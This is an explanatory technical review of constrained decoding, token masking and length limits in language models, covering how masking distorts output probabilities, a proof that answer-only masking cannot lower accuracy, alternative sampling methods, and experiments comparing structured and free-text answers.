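# Structured decoding and token limits: do constrained outputs reflect a language model's reasoning?

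## Constrained decoding, token limits and what it means for an answer to reflect reasoning

Constrained decoding restricts what a large language model can generate at each step so that its output fits a required format. Developers often combine it with length limits, and researchers use both when they test models. Constrained answers are easy to process but harder to interpret, because a model that has to reply with one of four letters, or within a hundred words, may give a different answer than it would have given unconstrained, or may reach the same answer in a different way.

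Fixed formats are needed largely because other software has to read the output. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives web navigation, data extraction and tool use as examples. The programs receiving the output usually require JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields between braces, and one misplaced comma can stop them. *Structured outputs*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, lists invalid syntax, missing fields and values of the wrong type as common failures. *Structured outputs in vLLM* (2025), an article by the software company Red Hat about a program for running language models, gives a simpler example. Code that accepts only the word "green" cannot use the reply "While I don't see color, I think green is a lovely option."

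Evaluators have the same problem on a larger scale, because a script can check ten thousand letters against an answer key but cannot reliably grade that many paragraphs. Length limits are meant to save money and time. Users pay for each token (a word or part of one) that a model produces, and shorter responses arrive sooner, as OpenAI notes in its help page on controlling response length.

### How token masking works

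A language model produces one token at a time from a fixed vocabulary. For each new token the network runs once. This run, a forward pass, takes in the prompt and everything generated so far, and yields a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(v \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. A sampler picks one token, the software appends it to the text, and this repeats until the sampler picks a stop token.

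The sampler can either always take the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), greedy decoding continues the prompt "Once upon a time" with a young girl in a small village, while random sampling continues it with rivers that run backwards. Even without constraints, the model's answer may therefore be one draw among many possible ones.

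Token masking changes the logits before the sampler chooses a token. The software sets the logit of every forbidden token to minus infinity, as *XGrammar-2* (2026) describes. Softmax then gives those tokens zero probability and distributes all the probability among the permitted ones. Under the exact rule in *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026), the mask permits an ordinary token if the text would still have at least one valid completion after it, and permits the stop token only if the text is already complete and valid.

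A short example shows the rule at work. In August 2024 OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explained the method with a schema, a formal description of a JSON format, that allows a single field named `value` containing a number. Suppose that a user sends this schema with the question of how many legs a spider has. The software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid text. It then computes a new mask before each token:

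| Text so far | What the mask permits next | What it blocks, for example |
|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | an opening brace, alone or with a quotation mark | `A`, `Eight`, `8` |
| `{"val` | the rest of the field name, such as `ue` | `{`, or `id`, which would spell "valid" |
| `{"value":` | a space, a minus sign or a digit | a quotation mark, `eight` |
| `{"value":8` | a further digit, a decimal point, a closing brace | the stop token, any word |
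| `{"value":8}` | the stop token | any further field or sentence |

The schema determines almost all of this answer. What the model has learned about spiders matters mainly in the third row. Suppose that in that row the model assigns a probability of 0.30 to `8`, 0.10 to `6`, and the remaining 0.60 to tokens that cannot begin a number, such as the quotation mark before a spelled-out "eight". The mask removes those tokens, and rescaling raises `8` to 0.75 and `6` to 0.25, which keeps the ratio between them at three to one. However, the finished output does not show that, without the mask, the model would probably have chosen one of the removed tokens.

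*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) measures how much choice a mask leaves in "free bits", the base-2 logarithm of the number of permitted tokens, summed over all steps. A fixed string scores zero, a choice between four single-token letters scores two bits, and an open text field with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens scores about 17 bits per token. Free bits describe only the mask, so the model may put nearly all its probability on one token even where the mask permits every token. Where only one continuation is possible, some software adds it without using the model's predictions. Geng and colleagues report that Guidance, one of the constrained-decoding programs they tested, fast-forwards through certain steps, and in 2025 Red Hat described a similar feature under development for vLLM. A field name added this way is the developer's text, so an evaluator can learn nothing about the model from it.

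The same mechanism handles simpler and richer constraints. A list of options such as red, blue and green is a very small grammar. A regular expression, a compact pattern for matching text, can require a date to be written as four digits, two digits and two digits. Context-free grammars can also describe structures that nest inside themselves, such as a web page element that contains other page elements.

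Multiple-choice tests often use forced choice, which permits only the listed options, with no neutral answer or refusal. Many evaluators use first-token reading, in which they take the most probable option letter at the first output position as the model's answer, without generating a full reply. If each option is a single token, greedy decoding under a mask that allows only the option letters picks the same letter.

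A mask guarantees only the form of an output. The incorrect output `{"value":6}` satisfies the spider schema, and *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes more generally that a JSON response can conform to its schema and still be false. Commercial systems do not always guarantee even the form. Anthropic warns that a refusal takes precedence over the schema and that a response may break off when it reaches its token limit.

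The mask is also usually combined with other methods. When a developer requests structured output from Claude, Anthropic automatically adds a prompt that explains the expected format, and OpenAI trained its 2024 model to handle complicated schemas before adding the mask. A developer can also ask for JSON in the prompt without enforcing it. "Structured output" covers all these arrangements, so a comparison between structured and free answers may change both the prompt and the decoder. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) varies the two separately for this reason.

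### Why written reasoning gives a model further computation

A language model predicts each token in a forward pass through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. Writing out intermediate steps offers a way around this limit, because each token the model produces becomes input to every later pass. For example, a model that must answer 17 × 24 immediately has to work out the leading 4 of 408 in the first pass after the question. If it first writes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, it only has to add the two results.

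Reasoning that a model writes out before or alongside its answer is called a chain of thought (CoT), and an answer given without any is a no-CoT answer. A chain of thought can help with a calculation because generating its tokens gives the model additional passes. These passes take place whatever the tokens say, so the words may not describe the calculation correctly.

Many current models have a thinking mode, in which they write a separate reasoning trace before the visible answer. Anthropic's *Thinking* contrasts this with answering in a single pass, where the model has no scratch work and no chance to change its approach halfway. Thinking mode is easy to combine with token masking. In one common arrangement, which Lee and colleagues test, the model samples its reasoning freely and the mask applies only to the answer. Two-pass generation achieves a similar separation with two calls. The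 model answers freely in the first, and the second converts that answer to the required format.

A developer can instead put the reasoning inside the structured output. For the question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, OpenAI gives an example schema with a field for reasoning steps followed by a field for the answer. The order matters because a token can depend only on tokens that precede it, so a reasoning field that comes after the answer cannot have contributed to it, however sensible it looks. A developer can produce this order by accident. Claude's structured outputs place required fields before optional ones, so an optional reasoning field listed first in the schema will appear after a required answer.

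Evaluators can control and see less of a model's reasoning than these descriptions suggest. According to Anthropic's documentation, a different model writes the text in a thinking block as a summary, and no setting returns the raw chain of thought. OpenAI likewise offers summaries but hides the raw reasoning tokens, according to *Reasoning models*. Some models, including Claude Opus 5.5, reject requests to switch thinking off, which makes a true no-CoT answer hard to obtain from them. Conversely, when a developer forces a tool call on Claude models that allow it, the response begins with the call and contains no thinking block, so the format constraint also removes the reasoning, perhaps without the developer noticing.

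### Four kinds of length limit

People speak of a "token limit" or a "budget" for four quite different interventions, and each affects the answer in its own way.

A hard token cap stops generation when the output reaches a set number of tokens, whether or not the answer is finished. The software enforces the cap without changing the model's probabilities. In both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, the count includes hidden reasoning as well as the visible answer, so a model can reach the cap before it writes any visible text. The user then pays for the reasoning but receives no answer. OpenAI recommends that developers who are starting out reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output together. If an evaluator marks empty or broken responses as wrong, the score combines problems the model could not solve with those it did not have enough tokens to finish.

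An instruction to be brief, such as "Write a 50-word summary", is part of the prompt, so it alters the probabilities from the first token onward, but nothing enforces it. Several settings that sound like limits aren't strictly enforced either. OpenAI's verbosity setting influences the level of detail without imposing a maximum, and Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* describes its effort setting as soft guidance. According to the same page, adding "Answer directly without deliberating" to a message suppresses thinking on that turn, so a request about style can also reduce computation. Even a thinking budget stated in tokens, which some older Claude models accept, is a target rather than a strict cap, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*.

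Budget forcing ends a model's reasoning at a set length and makes it answer from what it has written so far. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) describes one procedure, in which a first call runs under a token cap. If the cap cuts the reasoning short, the software appends a marker that closes the reasoning, followed by the words "Final Answer:", and the model continues. Unlike a plain cap, this always gives the model a chance to answer. *ThinkBit* (2026) uses budget forcing to separate whether a model finishes its reasoning trace from whether it solves the problem.

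Researchers can also force a model to reason for longer. *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes appending the word "Wait" to prompt a model to continue reasoning. In a study of auction bidding, *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) fixes the length at values from 0 to 768 reasoning tokens by blocking the stop token until the model reaches the target, and then takes the most likely letter among the listed options. Because decoding is greedy, each shorter trace is the beginning of the longer ones, so the researchers can follow one line of reasoning as it grows. Both the length of the reasoning and the choice among listed options are forced. The paper therefore treats forcing as a measurement device and takes the figure that matters for deployment from runs in which the model stops by itself.

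Training for brevity, for instance by rewarding correct answers that are also short, changes the model's weights. The model then gives short answers even without a limit on its output, so removing a setting will not bring the longer reasoning back. To find out what the training changed, an evaluator has to compare the model with its earlier version.

### Four tests of "reflecting reasoning"

The question of whether a constrained answer reflects a model's reasoning is too vague to test. It combines at least four narrower questions, about probabilities, accuracy, agreement and cause, and the same answer can do well on one and badly on another.

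The test of probabilities compares the constrained answers with the valid answers that the model would have produced by itself. Imagine that the model writes freely a very large number of times and that someone throws away every text that breaks the format. What remains has the distribution

$$p^{*}(x) \propto p(x)\cdot \mathbf{1}[x \in L(G)]$$

where $p(x)$ is the model's own probability for the whole text $x$, and the last factor is 1 if the text belongs to the language $L(G)$ that the grammar defines and 0 otherwise. This is the target that Lee and colleagues set out for sampling methods that try to preserve the model's distribution. Token masking rescales one step at a time instead, and can therefore distort the probabilities of whole answers.

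Accuracy is the more practical concern for most developers, who need to know whether the model gets as many questions right under the constraint as without it. Lee and colleagues define the format tax as the score of free answers minus the score of constrained ones. Measuring it requires questions with known correct answers, or at least a trusted judge of quality. The measure doesn't cover opinions, and a model can score the same in both conditions while getting different questions right.

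For opinions and values, the natural comparison is with the model's answer when an evaluator asks the same question openly. Suppose a model nearly always declines to choose between two political parties in open conversation, but an evaluator forces it to pick one by letter. Its letters may match the target distribution above exactly, because that distribution also excludes refusals. They still disagree with the model's ordinary answer, so a report that the model "prefers" one party would be misleading.

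Researchers often describe answers of this kind as a model's beliefs. Here, a belief means only an answer that the model gives consistently across different ways of asking and that its internal state supports. Showing that support requires evidence from inside the network, for example from a probe, a small classifier trained to read information such as the coming answer from the model's activations. This definition leaves open whether language models have beliefs in any fuller sense.

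The test of cause is whether the displayed reasoning produced the answer. A plausible explanation next to a correct answer is weak evidence, since the model may have computed the answer before writing the explanation. Researchers need to intervene by shortening or removing the reasoning, or inserting an error into it, and then checking whether the answer changes. A probe can add evidence on timing if it detects the final answer in the model's activations before the written reasoning reaches it. If a provider returns only a summary of the reasoning, outside evaluators cannot run most of these checks on the original text.

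## Mathematical analysis: what masking tokens does to the model's probabilities

Token masking guarantees a valid output, but it usually changes how often each valid output appears. Two short formulas show why. The change can be large even with a very simple model and grammar.

### The masked distribution and its target

With its rescaling constant written out, the target distribution for a complete output $x = x_1 \dots x_n$ is

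$$p^{*}(x)=\frac{p(x)\cdot\mathbf{1}[x\in L(G)]}{P_{\text{valid}}},\qquad P_{\text{valid}}=\sum_{x'\in L(G)}p(x')$$

$P_{\text{valid}}$ is the probability that the model produces a valid output when it writes freely. Masking rescales at every token instead. If $V_t$ is the set of tokens that the mask permits at step $t$, then

$$q(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\frac{p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\cdot\mathbf{1}[x_t\in V_t]}{Z_t},\qquad Z_t=\sum_{v\in V_t}p(v\mid x_{<t})$$

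Here $Z_t$ is the share of the model's probability that survives the mask at that step. Multiplying the steps together gives the masked probability of a whole valid output:

$$q(x)=\frac{p(x)}{Z_1 Z_2\cdots Z_n}$$

The target distribution divides the probability of every valid output by the same number, so it preserves the model's ratios between them. Masking divides each output's probability by that output's own product of $Z_t$ values. The more probability the mask removes while an output is generated, the smaller this product is and the more masking raises the output's probability. The two distributions agree only if the product is the same for all valid outputs, as it is when an evaluator reads only one token.

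*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference with an example adapted from *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024). A model writes five binary digits and gives 0 and 1 equal probability each time. The grammar accepts every string that begins with 1, but only 00000 among those that begin with 0, so 17 of the 32 possible strings are valid. These are equally likely, so each has a probability of 1/17 under the target.

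The mask allows both digits at the first step because each can still lead to a valid string, so half of all runs begin with 0. In those runs, the mask removes 1 at every later step, and the output can only be 00000.

| | 00000 | Each of the 16 strings that begin with 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 1/32 | 1/32 |
| Product of the $Z_t$ | 1/16 | 1 |
| Probability under masking | 1/2 | 1/32 |
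| Probability under the target | 1/17 | 1/17 |

An evaluator who drew a thousand masked outputs would see 00000 about 500 times and might conclude that the model strongly favours it, even though the model has no preference.

The error arises because masking looks only one token ahead. It checks whether a permitted token can lead to a valid output and ignores how much probability lies behind that token. The correct rule, which Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, take from Park and colleagues, weights each token by its future:

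$$p^{*}(x_t\mid x_{<t})\propto p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\cdot c(x_{1:t})$$

The factor $c$, or expected future grammaticality, is the probability that the model will end with a valid output if it continues freely from that point. In the example, $c$ is 1/16 when the first digit is 0 and $c$ is 1 when the first digit is 1, which gives first-digit probabilities of 1/17 for 0 and 16/17 for 1. Masking effectively sets $c$ to 1 for every permitted token. Computing $c$ exactly is infeasible for most real grammars because it requires summing over every possible continuation.

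Greedy decoding can fail in a similar way. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model puts most of its probability on "great" and "huge", but the grammar forbids both. The most probable word left is "real", which the model continues as "real disaster", although the grammar also permits "major success". The model chooses the most probable permitted word at every step, yet the phrase means the opposite of what it was likely to write.

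### When the removed probability is itself an answer

Even a perfect sample from the target can be misleading. Suppose an evaluator asks a model to choose between options A and B, and the model's reply begins with "It depends" 90% of the time, A 6% of the time and B 4% of the time. For simplicity, treat "It depends" as a single token. If the mask permits only the two letters, $Z_1$ is 0.10, and rescaling turns 6% and 4% into 60% and 40%. Greedy decoding with this mask returns A every time.

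The evaluator sees a moderate preference for A. A second model that, without masking, answers A 60% of the time and B 40% would produce the same results. The evaluator therefore cannot tell from the masked output whether a model has a real leaning or nearly always declines to choose.

The missing 90% of replies may also favor one option. Suppose that two thirds of the replies beginning with "It depends" go on to recommend B, and the rest recommend A. Across all its free replies, the model then recommends B 64% of the time and A 36%, which is the opposite order from the masked result.

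In this example masking does not distort the target, since there is only one step and the target is also 60% to 40%. A more accurate sampling method would therefore change nothing. The evaluator is missing the value of $Z_1$. Tuccio and colleagues point out that rescaling can give a high constrained probability to an output to which the model assigns a low probability, so they score outputs with the unmasked probabilities. An evaluator with access to the logits can do the same and report that A and B together received only 10%. Adding a neutral option to the list can also reveal some of the probability that masking removed.

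### A proof that masking does not lower accuracy

Distorted probabilities do not necessarily lead to worse answers. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that masking tokens in the answer cannot lower expected accuracy if the prompt, the reasoning trace and the expected format stay the same and the mask permits the correct answer.

The argument needs only the formula for $q(x)$. Let $R$ be a finished reasoning trace and $y^{*}$ the correct answer in the required form. Without a mask, a sampled answer is correct with probability $p(y^{*}\mid R)$. With a mask, the probability is

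$$q(y^{*}\mid R)=\frac{p(y^{*}\mid R)}{Z_1^{*} Z_2^{*}\cdots Z_n^{*}}\;\geq\; p(y^{*}\mid R)$$

where $Z_t^{*}$ is the share of probability that survives the mask at step $t$ on the way to the correct answer. Each share lies above 0 and cannot exceed 1, so dividing by their product cannot make the result smaller. Accuracy rises as soon as the mask removes any token with positive probability along that path. Because this holds for every question, it also holds for the average over a test. Greedy decoding gives the same guarantee more directly: if the correct token is the most probable of all tokens at each step, it is also the most probable of the permitted ones.

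The measured effect of masking depends heavily on what counts as correct. In the earlier question about a spider's legs, masking raised the probability of the digit `8` from 0.30 to 0.75 by removing tokens with a combined probability of 0.60. Suppose that 0.55 of that 0.60 would have led to the word "eight" in quotation marks. Accuracy would then rise from 30% to 75% if graded by a program that accepts only digits, but fall from 85% to 75% if graded by a person who also accepts the word.

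Nguyen and colleagues use the strict count, under which a correct answer is wrong if the software cannot extract it. In one of their examples, a model had to join the last letters of eight names. It wrote the correct string in correct JSON but wrapped the JSON in a Markdown code fence (markers that set off a block of code), so the researchers scored the answer as a failure. They concede that this may seem harsh, but argue that anyone who accepts fenced JSON should write a schema that permits it, since otherwise the mask excludes a correct answer and the proof no longer applies. The strict count is fair for a developer whose program would reject the fence, but it makes the unconstrained answers look worse than they are to a researcher who wants to know whether the model solved the puzzle.

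Masking can also raise accuracy without making the output a faithful sample of the model's distribution. If the correct string in the five-bit example is 00000, masking raises accuracy from 1/32 to 1/2, although the model's own probabilities are unchanged. If the correct string is 10110, accuracy stays at 1/32, whereas sampling from the target would raise it to 1/17. Both outcomes are consistent with the proof. An evaluator therefore cannot treat the frequency of a masked answer as the model's confidence in it.

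A tighter mask can raise accuracy further because it adds outside information about the answer. For example, a model's reasoning correctly listed four last letters as a, a, d and y, but the model then wrote "aaday". When Nguyen and colleagues supplied the length by requiring exactly four letters, the output became "aady".

The proof assumes a fixed reasoning trace, so it covers only cases in which the mask applies to the answer alone. Nguyen and colleagues consider the case in which a model also has to reason inside the constrained format, where the mask may change the reasoning. Accuracy falls to zero if the constraint excludes every correct combination of reasoning and answer, and becomes perfect if it permits only correct ones. A realistic constraint permits some correct and some incorrect combinations, and the mathematics does not determine whether accuracy rises or falls.

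The proof also assumes a fixed prompt. An instruction to answer in JSON changes $p$ before any mask applies, and the proof does not bound that change. In the accompanying experiments, Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the accuracy gap between formats to such differences in the prompt.

### When the constraint does not fit the task

A constraint can easily forbid a correct answer by accident. Geng and colleagues describe a model that would answer an arithmetic question with "89,000", but the grammar permits only digits. After "89", the mask blocks the comma, and the model may continue to "890000", which is the wrong number. The software raises no error because both 89000 and 890000 satisfy the grammar.

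The danger is greatest when the model puts nearly all its probability on the comma. Masking the comma leaves only continuations to which the model gave very low probability, and their relative probabilities may be a poor guide to the right number of zeros. Geng and colleagues call this a hypothetical toy example. It shows how masking could spoil an answer but gives no evidence of how often this happens. It is also compatible with the no-harm proof, because a strict marker would have rejected "89,000" even without the mask.

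Even when a schema is well chosen, the software that enforces it can block outputs that the schema allows. Geng and colleagues tested four open-source programs on the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories. In the versions they tested, Llamacpp blocked allowed outputs in 18 categories, Outlines in 16, Guidance in 7 and XGrammar in 5.

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, measured the harm such a mismatch can do. They asked six models to write programs in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with declared data types. The constraint, taken from earlier research, checked types as the model wrote. It did not support some valid features of the language, including calls to functions defined later in the program.

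One task required counting palindromes, numbers that read the same in both directions. Writing freely, a model called a function named `isPalindrome` and defined it below. Under the constraint, the model wrote `is`, but the mask blocked the rest of the name because the function did not exist yet. The model then completed the name as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. The program passed the type check but gave wrong results. In other runs, a forced choice like this made the model repeat the same text until it reached a limit.

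Free generation produced more working programs than constrained generation in almost every setting. On one standard set of problems, with little randomness in sampling, 82.3% of the programs Qwen-2.5-32B wrote freely passed all tests, compared with 72.3% of those it wrote under the constraint. Some of the loss came from runs that exceeded 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens, but only 3.5% of this model's constrained runs did so. The researchers also checked 4,231 programs that the smallest model had written freely and that compiled without errors, and found that the constraint would have rejected 982 of them, nearly a quarter.

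A second experiment varied the constraint. The models had to write documents in TOML, a simple format for configuration files with lines such as `port = 80`. One grammar covered the full TOML syntax. Another differed only in forbidding a space before the equals sign, which is optional in TOML. The table gives the percentage of documents that exactly matched the reference solution.

| Model | No constraint | Complete grammar | No space before `=` |
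|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 31.3 | 48.1 | 28.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 40.3 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B | 62.5 | 62.5 | 1.9 |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model most, because about 40% of the documents it wrote without constraints contained errors. This fits the proof, which implies a gain only where the mask removes invalid tokens. Under a trivial restriction, the largest model's score fell to 1.9%, mostly because about 97% of its runs hit a time or token limit and left the document unfinished. Forbidding comments, by contrast, did not lower any model's score. The effect of a constraint therefore depends less on how many outputs it forbids than on whether it forbids the ones the model would normally write.

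Biagiola and colleagues found that additional training can narrow the gap between constrained and unconstrained scores. When they rewarded Qwen-2.5-32B for TypeScript programs that the constraint accepts, its constrained score rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below its unconstrained score of 82.0%.

### Ways to sample from the right distribution

Common programs such as XGrammar and Outlines use plain masking. Several methods come closer to the target, but all need extra computation at some stage.

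Rejection sampling is the simplest of them. The software generates unconstrained outputs and discards the invalid ones. The remaining outputs follow the target distribution exactly, but each takes $1/P_{\text{valid}}$ attempts on average. When Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for test scripts for the database program SQLite, only 2 of 500 outputs satisfied the grammar. At that rate, one valid script takes about 250 attempts.

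Park and colleagues proposed grammar-aligned decoding, which aims to produce valid outputs that follow the model's distribution. Their algorithm, ASAp, starts as plain masking and records the invalid continuations it encounters. It subtracts their probability from its estimate of $c$ and uses the new estimate for the next sample. In the five-bit example, a single draw of 00000 reveals all the blocked branches behind the initial 0. The estimate falls to 1/16, and the next draw follows the target distribution.

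Real grammars have far more dead ends. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp can exclude an error only after discovering it, so it becomes about as slow as rejection sampling when there are many possible errors. According to Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, Park and colleagues' tests show that ASAp can need thousands of samples before it begins to converge. Its estimates can also get worse before then. After 100 samples of the SQLite scripts, ASAp was further from the target than plain masking.

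Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues instead use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that reach a distribution through repeated small changes. Their sampler begins with a masked output $x$, cuts it off at some point and generates a new ending under the mask. It then accepts the new version $y$ with probability

$$\alpha(x,y)=\min\left\{1,\;\frac{p(y)\,r(x\mid y)}{p(x)\,r(y\mid x)}\right\}$$

where $r(y\mid x)$ is the probability of proposing $y$ when the current output is $x$. The unknown $P_{\text{valid}}$ cancels out, which makes the rule practical. Suppose that the sampler always redraws the entire string in the five-bit example. It accepts every move from 00000 to a string such as 10110, but accepts the reverse move only once in 16 times. This exactly offsets the tendency of masking to propose 00000 too often.

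Every intermediate output is valid, so a developer can stop the process at any time and accept some remaining bias. The researchers prove that further steps never increase the distance to the target, provided the sampler sometimes redraws from the beginning. However, the model must generate at least part of a new output at each step.

Sequential Monte Carlo develops many partial outputs at once. Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023) applied it to language models in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*. In a simple version, each partial output has a weight, which the software multiplies by $Z_t$ at every step. From time to time, the software copies high-weight outputs and drops low-weight ones. In the five-bit example, strings that begin with 0 lose half their weight at each of the four later steps, so few survive. Lew and colleagues report that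 the method takes about as much computation as beam search, a standard method that also keeps several candidates. Princis (2025), in *TreeCoder*, notes that it suits graphics processors but needs more memory. With a small set of candidates, it only approximates the target.

Özgü and colleagues reduce the computation needed for each output by estimating $c$ in advance. Masking software already contains a parser, which tracks the current position in the grammar, and a lexer, which tracks progress within the current word. Their method, SHIM, uses this information and the candidate token to predict the probability that the output will end up valid. For each grammar, they collect 1,000 unconstrained outputs, record which are valid, and train a small statistical model on them in at most five minutes. During generation, SHIM adds the logarithm of the predicted probability to the logit of each permitted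 token.

Özgü and colleagues tested SHIM with Mistral-7B-Instruct on 14 grammars for short logical formulas. A version based on logistic regression came closer to the target than plain masking on 12 of them. It took 2.52 seconds per output on average, compared with 2.97 for masking and 16.62 for ASAp. They stopped ASAp at 100 samples, so the comparison with it covers only small budgets. Results were less consistent on four database queries, and plain masking came closest to the target on one.

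SHIM is still an approximation, because the model can continue two texts differently even when they share the same position in the grammar. It also needs enough valid examples to learn from. If a model succeeded as rarely as in the SQLite test, 1,000 unconstrained outputs would include only about four valid ones.

Tuccio and colleagues move the extra computation into training. They generate outputs under a grammar and reward the model for those that preserve the information in the input and to which the original model assigns high probability. After this training, greedy decoding with a mask scored 9.8 points higher on average over three tasks, with no additional computation per answer. The method suits developers who want better constrained outputs, but it changes the model's weights, so evaluators can't use the improved outputs to tell what the original model would have answered.

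## Experiments that switch the output format on and off

The no-harm proof does not cover prompts that ask for JSON or models that reason inside the format, and both are common. Researchers have measured the combined effect by giving models the same questions with and without a required format. The reported effects range from serious harm to a small benefit, largely because the experiments changed different things between the two conditions and counted correct answers differently.

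### The 2024 dispute

Tam and colleagues at the company Appier started the argument in 2024 with *Let Me Speak Freely?* They compared free text with the data formats JSON, XML and YAML, and reported that models reasoned worse under format restrictions, with larger losses under stricter ones. But structured answers did better on several classification tasks, where the model only has to choose a label.

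The largest drop in accuracy was on Last Letter, a test in which the model joins the last letters of four names, so that "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" gives NRDN. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved about 70% of these puzzles in free text and fewer than 10% in JSON. Kurt disputed the result in *Say What You Mean*, written on behalf of .txt, a company that sells software for constrained decoding. He found that the recorded JSON prompt included the instruction "You must use the tool" but did not name a tool, mention JSON or list any fields, so even a model that could solve the puzzle lacked the information it needed to write its answer in the expected format.

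Kurt also objected to Tam and colleagues' use of a second model, Claude 3 Haiku, to find the answer in each free reply. He compared three ways of reading one set of recorded replies. A strict text pattern, based on the wording that the prompt requested, gave an accuracy of 35%. Claude's readings gave 57%, and a looser pattern that accepted "e-S-S-E" for ESSE gave 61%. Changing only the reading method therefore moved the score by up to 26 points.

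Kurt then ran the three disputed reasoning tasks again with the same model:

| Task | Unstructured | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 77% | 78% |
| Last Letter | 73% | 77% |
| Shuffled Objects (tracking a series of swaps) | 41% | 44% |

These scores make the prompt a far more likely cause of the original collapse than JSON itself. They are weaker evidence for Kurt's claim that structure improves performance. The gain on Last Letter is about six of 150 questions, and he tested only one model. His constraint also required exactly four letters, so it revealed the answer's length as well as setting its format.

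*Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports further errors in the 2024 prompts. In Shuffled Objects, two task descriptions listed seven options, A to G, but told the model to choose one of "four". Some of the worked examples came from a different task, including one that described distance runners in Ethiopia and gave the answer "race". The original scores on this task are therefore hard to interpret in any format.

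### Separating the prompt from the mask

In April 2026, Lee and colleagues published a much larger experiment that varied the prompt and the mask separately. They tested six open-weight models and four closed models available only through a provider. The reasoning tasks were 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH-500), 198 graduate-level science questions with four options (GPQA) and 500 logic puzzles (ZebraLogic). Each model answered in free text, JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX.

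The required formats put a reasoning section before the answer section, so the models could still write out their steps. Lee and colleagues also accepted correct answers inside broken formats. For mathematics, they replaced automatic text matching with a model that judged whether two expressions were equivalent, because the matching had missed correct structured answers. This change alone reduced the average loss on MATH-500 from 10.1 points to 6.6.

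For the open models, they made 144 comparisons with free text, one for every combination of model, task, format and mask setting (on or off). They used McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that a model got right in one condition and wrong in the other. Accuracy fell significantly in 72 comparisons, rose significantly in 4 and did not change significantly in the other 68. Of the 72 drops, 40 were in mathematics. Only seven of the significant results were on GPQA, though its 198 questions also gave the test less power to detect differences.

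The next table gives each model's average accuracy in free text and the change, in percentage points, when it had to use a format.

| Model | Free text | Format requested | Requested and masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
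| GPT-5-nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

Most of the accuracy loss in the open models appeared before any mask was applied. Asking for the format, with a full prompt that showed both the grammar and worked examples, lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average. Adding the mask to the same prompt lowered it by a further 1.6. Lee and colleagues found a significant effect in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format. The prompt alone produced the effect in 36 of these, and the other 3 showed it only with the mask. The loss did not depend on whether the model followed the format. Masking raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%, compared with 61.5% in free text.

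These averages include large effects in both directions. Nemotron-3-Nano lost 24.7 points on MATH-500 when asked for LaTeX, but only 4.2 when a mask enforced it. GPT-5.4-nano showed the opposite pattern on the same problems, losing 2.7 points when asked for XML and 59.4 when a mask enforced it. Under the XML mask, it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating, and its outputs shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90. Under a JSON mask, it did slightly better than in free text.

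Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained GPT-5.4-nano for structured output in JSON and that the training did not carry over to other grammars. With the same XML prompt and mask, the older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7% and GPT-5.4-nano scored 29.5%, so the grammar itself did not make the problems unsolvable. The low score is consistent with the no-harm proof because the mask also covered the reasoning here. A developer cannot assume that masking will cause only the small average loss without testing the particular model and grammar.

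Three of the four closed models lost almost nothing when they were only asked for a format, and some gained. The gains were largest on the logic puzzles, where GPT-5.4-nano and Grok 4.1 Fast seem to have benefited from a template that made them work through the clues in order. Lee and colleagues read 100 of these cases for each model and found that most of the free-text failures were real reasoning errors. OLMo-3.1-32B also gained on the puzzles, but because a required reasoning field stopped it from guessing without any reasoning, as it had in 16% of its free-text responses.

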